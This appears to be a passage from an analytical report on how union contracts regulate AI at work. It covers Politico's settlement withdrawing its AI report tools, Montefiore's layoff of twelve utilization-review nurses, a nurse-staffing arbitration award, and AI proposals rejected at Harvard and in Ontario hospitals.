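### Why Politico shut the products down

The two sides then negotiated a remedy for months. In 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries. Report-Builder seems to have stayed available until that agreement, so subscribers could probably generate unreviewed reports for about a year.

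The notice duty alone would have given the union a weak claim to this result. If Politico had given the union 60 days' written notice of each launch and bargained in good faith, the notice term would have let the company introduce both tools over the union's objections. The natural remedy for skipping the notice is to give it late, so Politico could have relaunched Report-Builder two months after doing so.

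The oversight duty doesn't run out after 60 days, so Politico would have broken it again each time a subscriber generated a report that nobody checked. Having an editor check every report would have made the service slow and expensive, and subscribers were paying for instant reports. The oversight duty therefore probably did more than the notice duty to end Report-Builder, although neither side has explained what settled the negotiations. Live Summaries would have been easier to save, because an editor could have read each one if Politico had accepted a delay of a few minutes.

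The notice duty was useful to the union because a breach is easier to prove. It depends on whether Politico sent a letter, while lawyers can argue about how much supervision counts as oversight. With two violations, the union might also still have one if a court or a later arbitrator defined newsgathering more narrowly.

The settlement withdrew the AI products instead of improving the review of them. That stopped the tools' errors but also took away their correct answers. Politico told Tani that its subscribers had requested a customizable summary more than any other feature. Nobody published an error rate for either tool, so there is no way to tell whether subscribers gained or lost overall. The case also doesn't show whether an editor would have caught the mistakes, since no editor was assigned to look for them.

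The journalists will soon have to negotiate again, because their contract expires at the end of January 2027. Under its terms, the right to arbitrate grievances ends then too. Politico's leaders also said in the message to staff about the ruling that they would keep adopting AI and did "not plan on being left behind".

### Twelve nurses at Montefiore

Montefiore's 2026 contract includes a term on AI and staffing as well as the right to override AI. *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI* (Hughes, 2026) quotes part of the staffing term. If "artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing, or undermines members' ability to care for patients, the hospital is supposed to meet with the union to "avoid those impacts".

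The dispute concerns 12 nurses in utilization review. They read patients' charts, argue to insurers that treatment is medically necessary, and appeal when an insurer refuses to pay. Their work is itself a form of human review, because they can challenge denials like those Cigna's doctors signed in batches.

Soon after returning from the strike in February, the 12 Montefiore nurses had to start using a tool from Datavant, a health-data company, that shortens the process of sending patient information to insurers, according to The Real News Network's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them* (2026). Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, said that her colleagues told their union representatives about the change and that management didn't respond. Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* quotes a May 28 letter in which the hospital told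 all 12 nurses that it would eliminate their positions in 45 days. The hospital offered to look for suitable openings elsewhere in the hospital but didn't guarantee anyone a job.

The union and the hospital disagree about what is replacing the nurses. NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) describes it as AI-powered software and calls the layoffs a violation of the new contract. Montefiore told the Bronx Times that the union's version was "inaccurate and misleading" and that the technology was a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". Ajita Mathew, a nurse with 20 years at the hospital, said management had told nurses that Datavant wasn't AI. She said managers had also told them that "someone" would click on the relevant parts of a patient's chart and send them to the insurer, without saying whether this would be a nurse or a machine. Datavant's website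 calls the company's product an AI platform.

The nurses filed a grievance saying Montefiore hadn't met with them. According to Hughes, executives answered that they didn't know exactly which technology Datavant uses for the job, so the contract's AI language might not apply. Hughes was writing for Labor Notes, a magazine for union activists, and the hospital may put its case differently to an arbitrator. By early December 2026, nearly five months after the jobs were due to end, there was no report of a ruling.

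Winning the grievance might not bring the jobs back. The part of the clause that Hughes quotes requires a meeting aimed at avoiding staff losses, but it doesn't require that the meeting prevent them. An arbitrator could reinstate the nurses with back pay, but the hospital would probably argue that it would have eliminated their positions even after a meeting. World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026) argues that the layoffs prove the contract has no meaningful protection against AI. That conclusion is premature while the grievance is open, but the clause clearly didn't stop the hospital from sending the letters.

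Shuler asked Montefiore to "keep a licensed nurse on the final review". That would be a sign-off rule, and no published description of the contract includes one for this work. The override right probably won't help either. A nurse who has lost her job can't use it, and it covers patient care decisions, while the hospital calls the program nonclinical.

### Definitions, contractors and timing

The AI article in Politico's union contract doesn't define AI, and Hughes mentions no definition in Montefiore's clause. This hardly mattered at Politico, because the company had put "AI" in Report-Builder's name. At Montefiore, the hospital's reply depends on what counts as AI. The screenwriters' contract defines generative AI by how the technology works, but under a similar definition, nurses would still have to prove what technology a vendor's product uses. A clause covering any software or outside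 service that takes over members' work would be easier for them to enforce.

Using a contractor makes the problem worse. Shaiju Kalathil, a nurse on the union's executive board, told Hughes that the hospital denies employing AI but is giving the work to "a company that heavily uses A.I." Politico also worked with an outside company, but Politico sold the reports under its own name, with citations to its journalists' articles, so it could hardly claim not to know what the tool did. A hospital that buys a finished service may not know how the work is done. The union can ask Montefiore for information relevant to the grievance, but the hospital can't hand over details that it never asked Datavant for. A union contract could require the hospital to get those details before it signs with a vendor.

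The clauses also apply at different stages. Politico owed notice as soon as it intended to introduce a tool. Montefiore's duty to meet, as Hughes quotes it, arises when AI "causes" a reduction in staff. The union may have to show that AI caused the cuts, rather than a tighter budget or a reorganization, and the nurses may already have lost their jobs by the time it can.

Politico's journalists also had better evidence than Montefiore's nurses. They could read the mistakes on their homepage, and they taped printouts of Report-Builder's answers to a newsroom wall. If Montefiore's new process sends an insurer an incomplete file, the insurer may refuse to pay, but it could also refuse for several other reasons, and the hospital has laid off the nurses most likely to recognize the cause.

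Both procedures were slow compared with the decisions they were meant to control. The Montefiore nurses had 45 days between the letter and the end of their jobs, and Politico's journalists waited 15 months for a ruling. The port contract avoids this problem by having the arbitrator rule before the employer buys the equipment. A hospital contract could similarly require the hospital to keep its existing staff and process until an arbitrator rules, though the hospital would want a short deadline for the ruling in return.

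### A staffing rule with a number in it

Another dispute between NYSNA and a New York hospital ended with a $275,000 award for the nurses, which a court affirmed. In 2019 NewYork-Presbyterian agreed to a grid that set the number of nurses in its cardiothoracic intensive care unit, but the unit often had fewer than the grid required. The union filed a grievance in June 2023 covering the months since January, and the case went to arbitration five months later. Human Resources Director's *Court affirms $275,000 nurse understaffing award against New York-Presbyterian* (2026) describes the case.

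The hospital admitted that staffing had fallen below the grid but argued that it hadn't broken the contract because it had tried to hire more nurses. The arbitrator disagreed because the contract required a set number of nurses, not just an effort to find them. She ordered the hospital to pay a total of about $275,000 to the nurses who had worked the shifts that were short by three or more people. It isn't clear whether this is part of the roughly $400,000 in understaffing awards that Schreiber reported at the same hospital.

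NewYork-Presbyterian challenged the award in federal court and lost, then lost again on appeal on July 7, 2026. It argued that the contract didn't allow a payment and that the award was a punishment. The appeals court found that the payment compensated nurses for heavier workloads. It also noted that an earlier contract had only let the arbitrator order the hospital to follow the staffing guidelines, and that the current contract had dropped this limit. The court said the hospital could have bargained for language ruling out monetary awards.

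This reasoning could help unions enforce AI clauses, most of which don't seem to mention a remedy. If Montefiore's contract doesn't limit what an arbitrator can order, the nurses there could ask for compensation as well as a meeting. They would still have to show how the missed meeting harmed them, which is much harder than counting the nurses on a shift.

The grid was easy to enforce because anyone could compare it with the number of nurses who had worked. A human-review clause could also set a number. If a newsroom contract let an editor approve no more than 70 AI summaries in a seven-hour shift, the publisher's records would show whether she had approved more. An arbitrator would have much less to measure if the clause required only "human oversight." The limit wouldn't guarantee that she read the 70 carefully, but it would remove the most obvious reason not to, which is having too many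 to read.

The size of the award also matters. If each missing nurse would have cost the hospital $60 an hour (an invented wage), leaving three of them off a 12-hour shift would save $2,160, and an award of $275,000 would cancel out the savings from about 127 such shifts. If there were more than that, and the hospital didn't spend the savings on overtime or temporary staff, it would have come out ahead even after paying the award. The nurses also waited three and a half years after the first shortfalls for the appeals court to rule. The award paid them for working short-handed but did nothing for the patients who were in the unit at the time.

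### Unions that won no enforceable term

A union at Harvard proposed AI language for its contract, and the university rejected it. In June 2026 the union withdrew the proposal in return for a *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence*, under which the university may use AI "in its sole discretion". The union can raise concerns at a joint committee. If AI directly affects working conditions, the university will discuss it, but will bargain over the effects only to the extent that federal labor law already requires.

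Under the memo, the union could object if Harvard refused to hold a discussion, but not if nobody reviewed an AI system's output. The memo may even leave the union worse off than having no memo. Without it, the union could have argued that it had a right to bargain over some uses of AI before Harvard adopted them. Now Harvard can reply that the union already agreed to leave those decisions to management.

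The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) made a much smaller request, that hospitals notify it whenever they expected to use AI, and lost in interest arbitration. In this process, arbitrators write the disputed terms of a new contract instead of interpreting an existing one. Ontario uses it for hospital workers because they aren't allowed to strike. The contract covered about 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals, and AI was one of roughly 20 non-wage issues the union brought to the arbitration board.

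The three-member board rejected the proposal on August 17, 2026, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (October 2026). The board found that the contract's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI-related changes. The union therefore didn't get notice of every planned use, and a hospital might start using a small AI tool without telling anyone if the tool didn't count as a technological change.

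But the board's reason for refusing could help the union later. If an Ontario hospital replaced its staff with an outside service and claimed not to know whether the service used AI, the union could rely on the older article, which doesn't depend on the word "AI". The union would only have to show that the hospital had made a technological change of the kind the article covers. The contract expires in March 2027, so OPSEU can soon ask for the AI notice again.
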